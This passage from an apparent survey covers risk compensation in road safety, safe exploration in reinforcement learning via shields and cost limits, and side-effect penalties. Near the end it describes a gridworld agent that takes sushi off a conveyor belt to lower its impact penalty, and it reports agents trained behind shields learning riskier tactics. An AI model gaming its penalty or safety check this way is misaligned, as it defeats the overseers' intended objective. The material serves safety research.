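Only the switch from planes to cars clearly increased a measured total, and fear caused much of that switch. In the OxyContin and Houston studies, harm changed form, but the total did not detectably change. The cod closure probably did slightly more damage than good if we count damage to the seabed, but that conclusion is based on models.

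The formula also shows why an imperfect substitute can do so much harm. In Cicero and Ellis's survey of 153 OxyContin users, cited by Alpert and colleagues, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin. If that share held generally, deaths among people who replaced OxyContin would rise once heroin was more than about 1.4 times as deadly per user, even if the other 30% had stopped taking drugs. The share who must switch for deaths to rise is probably much smaller when people drive instead of flying. If driving a route were ten times as deadly as flying it, deaths would rise once more than one in ten of the people who gave up a flight drove instead.

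The trawlers differ because almost all the displaced fishing continued somewhere, so $s$ was close to 1 and the outcome depended mainly on $h$. A manager who can't stop boats from moving can still influence which seabed they move to. In Houston, $s$ was also about 1 if we count crashes, so the cameras' defenders have to argue that $h$ was well below 1.

The cases offer only limited support for the idea that a rule displaces less harm when the rule-maker is also responsible for the harm that moves. Houston was responsible for both types of crash, and the police recorded them in the same files, so the shift was easy to find once someone counted all the crashes. The European Commission was responsible for the seabed as well as the cod, because its fisheries policy includes protecting the marine ecosystem. It closed the cod box anyway, and Rijnsdorp and colleagues criticised it for not considering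 the wider effects. Landing records cover fish but not crushed shellfish, so the Commission's usual figures wouldn't have shown the damage.

Responsibility for the harm from OxyContin was more divided. Purdue Pharma controlled only its own pill, and the FDA regulates medicines but doesn't police the heroin trade. An official who looked only at misuse of OxyContin would have seen a success, and the FDA went on to encourage other companies to develop similar pills. Evans and colleagues warned that readily available substitutes can easily undo the benefits of such pills.

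Congress makes laws for both airports and highways, but the additional road deaths were scattered across the country and looked like any others. According to Bosveld, the victims' families believed the deaths were routine traffic accidents.

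## Risk compensation: less care after protection

Risk compensation means taking less care, or doing more of a risky activity, because one feels better protected. Unlike the bans in the last section, a seat belt, a helmet or a better brake leaves people free to travel as they did before, and it makes their mistakes less harmful. If they then drive faster or pay less attention, part of the benefit disappears and other people may face more danger. Insurers deal with a similar problem called moral hazard, in which people guard less carefully against losses that their insurance covers.

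In the notation used earlier, a ban shrinks the set of permitted actions $S$, while protection keeps $S$ the same but changes $U$, the agent's own ranking of those actions. A driver who brakes suddenly at a red-light camera is avoiding a fine, whereas one who brakes late because the brakes are good is giving up some of the extra safety for speed.

### A model of care

Suppose a driver chooses an intensity of driving, $e$. Higher intensity means more speed, shorter gaps or less attention, and crashes rise in proportion to it. The driver maximises

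$$Be - \frac{e^2}{2} - (1-s)Le.$$

The first term is the benefit of driving intensely, such as time saved. The second is the strain, which grows faster and faster as $e$ rises. The third is the expected loss from injury, where $L$ is the loss per unit of intensity for an unprotected driver and $s$ is the share of that loss that protection removes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the driver's choice:

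$$e = B - (1-s)L.$$

Let $B = 10$ and $L = 6$. Without protection, the driver chooses $e = 4$. With a seat belt that halves the injury from any crash, $s = 0.5$ and the driver chooses $e = 7$. In the table, one unit of intensity causes one crash and one unit of injury to an unprotected driver.

| | No belt | Belt, same driving | Belt, driver adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Driver's injuries | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
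| Crashes that could hurt others | 4 | 4 | 7 |

An engineer who assumes that driving won't change predicts that the driver's injuries will fall by half. They fall by only an eighth, so the driver's response offsets three-quarters of the expected benefit. Pedestrians and cyclists get no protection from the belt, and their exposure rises by 75%.

Suppose each unit of intensity also causes $k$ units of injury to other people. Total injuries then go from $4 + 4k$ to $3.5 + 7k$. The displacement ratio is $3k/0.5 = 6k$, and the total rises if $k$ is more than one-sixth.

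Weak protection can even leave the driver with more injuries. If the belt removed only 20% of the loss, the driver would choose an intensity of 5.2 and suffer 4.16 units of injury instead of 4. With these numbers, the belt has to remove more than a third of the loss before the driver's own injuries fall. The driver hasn't made a mistake in either case, because the time saved matters more to the driver than the extra injuries.

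Other people fare much better if the device prevents crashes instead of softening them, because it then protects them as well as the driver. Suppose better brakes halve the number of crashes at any given intensity, and the driver again raises the intensity from 4 to 7. Crashes fall from 4 to 3.5, so pedestrians are slightly safer even though the driver takes less care.

### The Peltzman effect

In the 1960s, US regulations began to require safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman published the first test of whether drivers had compensated for this equipment. Vrolix (2006) summarises his method in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Peltzman used US accident data from 1947 to 1972 to relate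 deaths before regulation to alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then projected this relationship forward to estimate how many people would have died without the new rules.

Peltzman's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that the safety rules had "not affected the highway death rate". Deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and accidents that damaged only property had increased. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, was more cautious about the cause and described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers. Economists now call this kind of response the Peltzman effect.

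The result depends heavily on the projection, because any omitted factor that made roads more dangerous after the mid-1960s would look like a failure of the safety rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found substantial reductions in deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham repeated the analysis in 1984 with data up to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. According to Vrolix, they found some additional deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the occupant lives the standards had saved. On that evidence, the displacement ratio was above 0 and well below 1.

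### Seat-belt laws

Laws that require people to wear seat belts are a better test of risk compensation than the equipment standards, because governments introduced the laws at different times. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if deaths outside cars rise after a law takes effect, drivers may have become less careful.

Several early studies of seat belts found this pattern. After Britain's seat belt law took effect in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They warned that other causes might explain the increases. Studies comparing belt use with death rates sometimes found that higher belt use went with more deaths of every kind.

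Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), explain how such a result could arise without risk compensation. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts save lives. Using data on US states from 1983 to 1997, they first reproduced the misleading result. When they controlled for permanent differences between states, higher belt use went with fewer deaths among people in cars.

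Danger can also change within a state over time, so they isolated the change in belt use that the laws caused. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. Weaker laws, enforceable only when police had stopped the driver for something else, raised it by about 11. The timing of these laws seems to have depended mainly on legislators' agendas and arguments about individual rights, not on recent deaths.

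In this version, a 10% increase in belt use reduced deaths among car occupants by about 1.3%. Deaths among people outside cars fell by an estimated 0.4%, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and the margin of error allows an increase of up to about 2%. The country had roughly 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 other road deaths a year, so the laws would have saved about 465 people in cars and caused at most 100 additional deaths outside them. The displacement ratio is therefore about 0.2 even near the unfavourable end of the range.

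One version of the analysis didn't fit the other results. It linked the stronger laws to about 9% more deaths outside cars and 6% fewer inside. Cohen and Einav couldn't explain the increase, though it disappeared when they measured deaths on an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one. Taken at face value, this result also gives a ratio of about 0.2. A more basic weakness is that a new belt law may come with a safety campaign that makes drivers more careful, which would hide some compensation.

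*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, by which time another 21 states had strengthened their laws. The stronger laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Most estimates for people outside cars were close to zero, but three of the four that gave larger states more weight showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from a weak law to a strong one. Some compensation is therefore still possible, but not enough to cancel the laws' overall benefit.

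The laws saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with an official figure of 5,536. They attribute the gap to the official calculation rather than to a large offset from less careful driving. The calculation relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from the belt use observed at the roadside.

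Some drivers take more risks when they wear a seat belt. Vrolix describes a Dutch experiment by Janssen in which people who didn't normally wear belts drove faster on a motorway when they had to wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers continued to drive faster and were also more inclined to follow other cars closely. In another experiment, people who drove a go-kart without a belt and then put one on also sped up. Such changes may be too small, or limited to too few drivers, to show up in a country's death counts.

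### Risk homeostasis and anti-lock brakes

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim than Peltzman. Under Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk. They compare it with the risk they perceive and change their behaviour until the two match. In the model above, the belted driver would increase intensity to 8, which would bring the driver's injuries back to 4 and double the danger to everyone else. Belts, brakes and wider roads would then have no lasting effect on a country's accident rate. Only measures that lower the target, such as rewards for drivers who haven't crashed, could help.

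Supporters of the theory cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, then returned to their previous level within about a year. This shows that people drive more carefully when they feel in danger and that the extra care fades as they get used to the change, but not that they would cancel out a permanent improvement in safety by driving less carefully.

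The theory is also hard to test because it provides no way to measure the target. If accidents fall permanently, a supporter can always reply that the target must have fallen too. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, rejected Wilde's statement that research on road safety had validated the theory. The seat-belt results are strong evidence against full compensation, since deaths in cars fell and stayed lower.

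The evidence on brakes is more favourable to Wilde. The psychologists Gibson and Crooks predicted in 1938 that better brakes wouldn't make driving safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. Researchers were able to test this prediction with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard.

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested risk compensation among taxi drivers in Munich. They randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. According to Vrolix, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns,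 kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other road users to react quickly to avoid a collision. Another year of records showed no overall difference in accidents, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

This is the strongest evidence of compensation for any of these devices, because random assignment kept cautious drivers from choosing the safer car. But taxi drivers may compensate more than other drivers, since they spend all day learning what their brakes can do and earn more by arriving sooner. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the route between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, and those without by 2.8 seconds. Sagberg and colleagues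 hadn't assigned the cars, so some of the difference may have come from the drivers.

Ordinary drivers may respond less. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, lent people cars fitted with recording instruments for two months, with the anti-lock brakes active for only one month. The brakes made no significant difference to any of the driving measures it examined. A month may be too short for someone to learn to rely on brakes that matter only in an emergency.

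Crash statistics did turn out worse than engineers had hoped. In another report, NHTSA noted that an apparent increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the brakes' benefits. Compensation is one possible cause, but at least three findings suggest others:

- Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with the brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time, even if neither driver has become less careful.
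- In a British study, TRL found more accidents among women and older men in cars with anti-lock brakes. It attributed this to features of the brakes that kept these drivers from getting the benefit, even when they knew about the system.
- Farmer and colleagues found fewer crashes that killed people outside the car with anti-lock brakes, but 24% more that killed its own occupants. Riskier driving alone should have endangered both groups. The brakes may have helped drivers to steer around other people but not to stay on the road.

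The total benefit was therefore close to zero in some early crash studies, but riskier driving probably explains only part of that. Later data were more favourable. When Hertz repeated an earlier US analysis in 2000, the increase in rollovers was the only harmful effect that remained statistically significant, though it was large enough to cancel most of the benefit.

### Bicycle helmets

Some cycling groups oppose helmet laws because they expect riders with helmets to take more risks. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, searched five research databases and found 23 relevant studies. By their count, 18 didn't support the idea that helmets lead to riskier riding, 3 had mixed results, and 2, both from the same laboratory, supported it.

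The count overstates how much is known, because most of the studies compared people who wore helmets with people who didn't. In ten of them, those with helmets behaved more safely, for example by drinking less alcohol before riding or breaking fewer traffic rules. Cautious people are probably more likely to buy a helmet, so this doesn't show whether wearing one changes how a person behaves.

Only three studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. The reviewers classified all three as not supporting risk compensation, but their classification of a Norwegian experiment is debatable. In that experiment, people who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one, while people who weren't used to helmets rode at about the same speed either way. The reviewers argue that risk compensation means becoming bolder after putting a helmet on, not slowing down after taking one off.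 Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, similarly criticise researchers for repeating a false conclusion about helmets without examining it.

They are right that the experiment doesn't show how a law would affect people who don't wear helmets now. But in the care model, a rider's choice depends only on the current level of protection, so taking a helmet off should reverse the effect of putting one on. The habitual wearers behaved as the model predicts, but the riders a helmet law would affect, those who don't usually wear one, did not.

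The two supporting studies are weak evidence that cyclists compensate. In one, participants took risks by inflating a balloon on a computer screen, which is very different from riding in traffic. In the other, the researcher rode a bicycle and found that motorists left less space when he wore a helmet. If that finding is right, the helmet made drivers less careful, which would still reduce its benefit. But the effect disappeared in a later analysis of the same data that counted only whether drivers passed within one metre.

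Evidence from a helmet law is consistent with most of the review. After New South Wales made helmets compulsory, use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77%, and the share who obeyed traffic rules increased slightly. Such a large rise in helmet use should have included many riders who would not have chosen to wear one, so cautious people's greater tendency to buy helmets can't fully explain the result.

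### Driver-assistance systems

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap from the vehicle in front. It takes over part of the driving, so people may compensate by paying less attention as well as by driving faster.

In a 1998 simulator study summarised by Vrolix, drivers with adaptive cruise control chose higher speeds, came closer to other cars and braked harder. In a 2004 test-track study, also summarised by Vrolix, Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers to press the brake when they saw the brake lights of the car ahead. With adaptive cruise control on, the drivers reacted within a safe time about a third less often. The effect was strongest among those who scored high on thrill-seeking.

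The danger was greatest when the system failed or met a situation it couldn't handle. Cruise controls of that period didn't detect stationary objects, and in one simulator study, drivers who used them hit a stationary queue more often than drivers who didn't, even though the researchers had told them about this limitation. In another study, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car in front when the system failed.

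The researchers arranged the failures, so these results don't show that the systems raise the total number of crashes. Suppose an unassisted driver hits the car ahead in 1 of every 1,000 dangerous situations, and an assisted driver does so in a third of the situations the system can't handle. Assistance then reduces crashes as long as the system fails in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 dangerous situations. A device can make people much worse at handling emergencies and still protect them overall if they rarely have to handle one. The same reliance can develop when a learning program trains with a component that blocks its unsafe actions.

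Researchers have started to study effects on people outside the assisted car. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) examines whether one car's driver-assistance functions affect injuries in the other car in rear-end and sideswipe collisions. But total injuries depend on the number of crashes as well as the injuries per crash, and the simulator results give more reason to worry about the number of crashes.

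### When people compensate, and how much

In a 2000 lecture, the injury-prevention specialist James Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely: people notice the measure, it affects how they feel or how they perform the task, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. The care model gives similar conditions. Protection raises the driver's intensity by $s \times L$, the share of the loss it removes multiplied by the loss the driver had in mind. A driver who doesn't notice the protection acts as if $s$ were zero. Someone who never thinks about crashing has an $L$ near zero, so they have little caution to give up.

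The Munich taxi drivers met all four conditions. They could feel the brakes working, earned more by driving faster and had nobody in the car to stop them. A seat belt is just as noticeable, but it doesn't make the car stop or turn any better. Vrolix cites several studies that found more compensation for devices that prevent crashes, such as brakes, than for devices that reduce injuries, such as airbags. This limits the harm to outsiders, because drivers compensate most for the devices that also protect other people.

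Elvik, a Norwegian researcher, adds that people are more likely to compensate if they were already adjusting to the danger. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road will probably speed up when it is widened. They will probably speed up under street lighting too, because they can see further. Elvik's review of lighting studies nevertheless found 28% fewer injury accidents in the dark on average. About 19% of the estimates showed an increase in accidents, but chance alone would produce some of these, so 19% is not the share of roads where drivers overcompensated.

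The best evidence on seat belts and helmets suggests that reduced care offsets none of their benefit, or too little to detect reliably. It probably offset part of the benefit of the American car standards of the 1960s. The early studies of anti-lock brakes come closest to showing a complete offset, at least among taxi drivers.

There is little evidence that people take enough extra risk to more than cancel out the benefit of protection. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes reports overcompensation in a driving simulator, where nobody can be hurt, and only in specific behaviours. A series of American studies found that injury claims rose for car models that gained airbags, relative to other models. When the researchers looked at each year separately, the increase appeared in two periods but not in two others. Drivers who expected to crash may also have been more likely to buy those models.

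A few studies of seat-belt laws also point to a rise in total road deaths. Vrolix reports that Calkins and Zlatoper found, in data on 48 US states, that the laws were associated with more road deaths overall in 1988 and, more weakly, in 1997. But two years of data can't easily separate the effect of a law from lasting differences between states, such as more dangerous roads. Cohen and Einav followed the states over 15 years, controlled for such differences, and found that the laws reduced total deaths.

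## Safe exploration: what agents learn behind a shield

Unlike taxi drivers who brake later because they have anti-lock brakes, a reinforcement learning program usually starts with no information about crashes. It tries actions, often at random, and gradually favours the ones that earn the most reward, so a robot may have to hit several people before it learns to keep away from them. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm during the trials.

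Training in a simulator avoids the harm only if the simulator is realistic enough. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to restrict an agent while it learns, such as limiting its average cost or using shields to block dangerous actions.

### Limits on average cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

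where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ is the limit. A common method charges the agent a penalty for each unit of cost and adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when the average cost is above $d$ and lowering it when the cost is below. The agent has to cause harm before the penalty reaches the right level, so early policies can exceed the limit.

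*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out that even the finished policy meets the limit only on average. A robot that injures nobody on 999 deliveries and ten people on the next has the same average as one that injures one person in every hundred deliveries. Discounting weakens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

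### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm finds the states in which the agent can still keep the rule, whatever the environment does next. The shield then blocks every action that could take the agent out of those states.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the agent must leave the valve in each position for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres and no water flows out, the tank can be full before the agent may close it again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

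A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it's unsafe. With the second kind, the designer has to decide what reward to record for the rejected action. Recording a punishment discourages the action but doesn't guarantee that it will disappear from the final policy. Recording the replacement's reward can teach the agent to prefer the unsafe action, because choosing it has always turned out well. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

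When the outcome of an action is partly random, there may be no completely safe choice. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore judge each action against the safest one available. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of breaking the safety rule if the agent takes action $a$ and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits $a$ if

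$$\theta \, p(a) \le \min_{a'} p(a'),$$

where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. At $\theta = 1$ it permits only the safest actions, and at $\theta = 0$ it permits everything. At $\theta = 0.5$ it permits up to twice the lowest available risk, which means 2% where the safest action carries 1%, and 40% where the safest carries 20%. Some action is always available, so the shield can't leave the agent without a permitted move, as happens to a robot that freezes in a crowd.

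This still limits only single steps, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices could break the rule with high probability. Their shield also looked only ten steps ahead. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, it raised the share of training games the agent won from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it.

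Jansen and colleagues also remark that accepting small short-term risks may limit risk in the long term, because the agent can explore more efficiently. If a strict shield allows a 0.1% risk of collision in each trial and the robot needs 20,000 trials to learn its task, we would expect 20 collisions. If a looser shield allows 0.3% but the robot needs only 5,000 trials, we would expect 15. Jansen and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't test it separately, but in their experiments they do loosen the shield whenever the agent stops making progress.

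### Playing Snake without the shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested how well agents play a two-player version of the computer game Snake after losing their shield. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield estimated the risk of a collision in every corridor and blocked those that were too dangerous.

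The researchers trained four agents for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield, and another had a strict shield that blocked any choice with more than a 1% risk. The third had the same strict shield but also lost 100 points for each blocked choice. The fourth had the same penalty but a permissive shield that blocked only risks above 50%. All three shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

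| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

In games without a shield, the agent trained behind the strict shield failed to win 302, compared with 130 for the agent trained without one. The penalties closed less than half of the gap. An agent can also lose without crashing, but the researchers counted collisions separately in unshielded test games during training, and the agent trained without a shield had the fewest. The pattern was the same in a more cautious set of agents that got no reward for cutting off the other snake, though in that set the strict shield with penalties reduced collisions considerably.

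Könighofer and colleagues attribute the plain shield's result to a lack of negative rewards. The agent never crashes, so a dangerous action can look as good as a safe one. They are less sure why the penalties didn't solve this. They suggest the penalty falls on an action that could lead to a crash later, rather than on the action that immediately causes it, which may make the danger harder to learn.

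### Driving without the filter

A driving simulation gave an even larger gap. In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) trained cars on a curved road with pedestrians standing at random places. Their shield was a filter that corrected the steering whenever the car was about to come too close to a pedestrian. The table gives the share of 200 test drives in which the car hit someone.

| Training | Hits with the filter off | Hits with the filter on |
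|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% | 0% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 44% | 0% |

The car trained with the filter had learned something about pedestrians, since it hit them less than half as often as the car trained without pedestrians. But it hit them five times as often as the car trained with pedestrians and no filter. When the researchers shifted the pedestrians' positions slightly, the rates for these two cars were 60% and 34%, respectively. The study trained only one car in each way, so luck may explain some of the difference.

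Whether such a filter lowers total harm depends on where the training takes place. Suppose the car had trained on real roads. Without the filter, its collision rate fell from 80% to 47% over 6,000 training drives, so it must have had at least 2,800 collisions. With the filter, it had three. If the engineers then removed the filter, the car trained with it would hit 35.5 more people per 100 drives than the car trained without it. After about 7,900 drives, these extra collisions would equal the number the filter had prevented in training. (The paper gives the number of training drives as 60,000 in some places, which would raise the 7,900 to about 79,000.) In a simulator, training collisions hurt nobody, so the filter prevents no harm there to offset the extra collisions on the road.

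### How this differs from risk compensation

As with anti-lock brakes, protection here goes with less careful behaviour, but for a different reason. The car trained behind the filter drove badly because it had almost never had the collisions that would have taught it to steer away, not because it felt safe.

The Snake agents behaved more like the Munich taxi drivers. All three agents that trained behind a shield tried to win by cutting off the other snake instead of avoiding it and collecting apples. The shield removes nearly all the risk from this otherwise dangerous tactic. In the care model, a driver whose protection removes the whole expected loss chooses the highest intensity worth the effort. A learning agent can make the same choice without knowing that it has a shield, because its rewards already reflect the protection.

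People can become more careful when they lose their protection. Norwegian cyclists who usually wore helmets, for example, rode more slowly without them. A policy frozen after training can't adjust this way, so the agent keeps the same habits when the shield is removed.

### Keeping the shield on

Könighofer and colleagues concluded that an agent needs its shield during deployment as well as training. With the shield on, the four Snake agents won between 906 and 925 games, and differences that small could be due to chance.

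Where simulated crashes are harmless, the same figures suggest another option, which is to train without a shield and add one for real use. In Snake, an agent prepared this way won 913 games and would still win 870 if the shield failed, compared with only 698 for the agent trained behind the strict shield. However, learning without a shield can be much slower, or fail altogether.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compares agents trained with and without a shield. In one task, the agent had to cross a grid without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and the number of catches kept rising throughout training. In another task, the agent crossed slippery tiles next to lava. The shielded agent earned high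 rewards early on and rarely fell in, while the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. The results, averaged over five training runs, show clear gains from shielding, but they don't show how the shielded agents would behave without their shields.

A permanent shield can greatly reduce performance. In one cart-balancing task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a shielded agent had a perfect safety record but earned an average reward of only 31. Two methods that limit average cost earned 152 and 171, with safety rates of 98% and 81%. In another task, with a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed safe but the backup controller chose all of its actions.

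The shield also needs a model of which actions are dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that improves as the agent collects data. But the agent must sometimes try actions the shield blocks to find out whether it is too strict, which brings back the original problem of unsafe exploration.

### Removing the shield gradually

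In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about removing the shield. Their agents could see only part of their surroundings and rarely received a reward. When the researchers switched the shield off after an initial period, or phased it out slowly, the agents kept their better performance. Phasing it out also led to fewer violations than training without a shield, though it didn't eliminate them.

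An example from the paper suggests why the result differs from Snake. An agent can enter one of three regions. One is a harmless dead end, another always leads to the goal, and the third also leads to the goal but carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that explores at random chooses the good region only a third of the time and may come to prefer the risky one if the reward there is closer. A shield that rules out the other two regions teaches the agent to go straight to the good one, and the agent has little reason to change once the shield is gone. In Snake, by contrast, the agent benefits from getting close to danger, so it needs to know exactly how close it can safely go.

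Phasing out the shield also gives the agent some of the experience it lacked, but allows some accidents. Carr and colleagues recommend removing the shield when it is too conservative, for example when it forbids states that are unfortunate but not critical to safety.

### Spreading a total risk over the steps

If the shield stays on, it can limit the risk of a whole run as well as of each action. In Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG, the agent learns a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy solely to avoid breaking the safety rule. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the task policy's proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below the step's budget $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

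As with risk allocation in motion planning, the budgets must add up to no more than $\epsilon$, the permitted risk for the whole run. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk then stays within $\epsilon$ for any task policy, provided the run starts from a state where the backup policy is safe enough and the shield checks each action correctly.

Dividing the budget equally is usually too cautious here as well, so RECREG can instead carry the unused budget forward. At each step it subtracts only the immediate risk of a violation, because the shield will count any later risk when the agent gets there.

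In four test tasks, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, another shield that enforces a total limit. Both methods met the required safety level in three of the tasks and missed it by less than about one percentage point in the fourth.

RECREG also assigns a value of zero to every action that the shield rejects, which stops the task policy from repeatedly proposing the same high-reward but forbidden action. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value. If all the permitted actions had negative values, a zero would make the forbidden action look best.

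A limit on each run doesn't limit the total harm from training. If an agent is allowed a 1% chance of breaking the rule in each run and always reaches that limit, it will break the rule an average of 100 times over 10,000 training runs.

### When a shield covers only one harm

A shield that prevents one kind of accident may cause more of another. Most shielding studies wouldn't reveal this, because they report only the reward and the number of times the agent broke the shielded rule. Ferlez and colleagues tested a filter that protected pedestrians but ignored kerbs, and that could change the car's steering but not its speed. During training, the share of drives in which the car hit a kerb fell from 100% to 8% without the filter, but only to 30% with it. The researchers attribute the difference to the filter steering the car away from pedestrians and towards the side of the road.

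By the end of training, the filter had removed about 47 pedestrian collisions per 100 drives and added about 22 kerb collisions. The displacement ratio is about 0.5 if all collisions count equally, and much lower if hitting a person counts for more than hitting a kerb.

Steering may not explain the whole increase. Each drive ended at the first collision, so a car that avoided the pedestrians drove further and had more chances to hit a kerb. Ferlez and colleagues write that the problem also appeared in testing. But the car trained with the filter completed the whole track in all 200 test drives with the filter on. If the same stopping rule applied, it can't have hit a kerb in any of them. Ferlez and colleagues suggest extending the filter to cover the edges of the road.

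## Penalties on side effects and the harm they leave out

An engineer who extends a car's shield to cover kerbs as well as pedestrians must still think of everything else the car could hit. Researchers developed impact penalties so that designers wouldn't have to list every such object. An impact penalty is a term in the agent's objective that lowers its score when it changes its surroundings, even in ways the designer never considered.

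Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step $t$, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is a state to compare the world with, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

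Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent can avoid breaking a vase by taking slightly longer to walk round it, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against all irreversible changes would therefore stop it from making the omelette. A suitably weighted penalty is larger than the benefit of saving time by walking into the vase, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

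### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. The agent is then penalized for every change since that moment, including changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a gridworld, a simulated grid that an agent crosses one cell at a time. The agent has to reach a goal square while a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

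Many penalties instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026). Two versions are common. The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so this baseline doesn't penalize the agent for leaving it alone. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency* (2019), is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It penalizes the agent once for each change, rather than for as long as the change lasts.

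Looking only one step back can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, doing nothing would no longer save it. Programs that use the stepwise baseline therefore often simulate the future too. They compare what happens if the agent acts now and then stops with what happens if it stops immediately.

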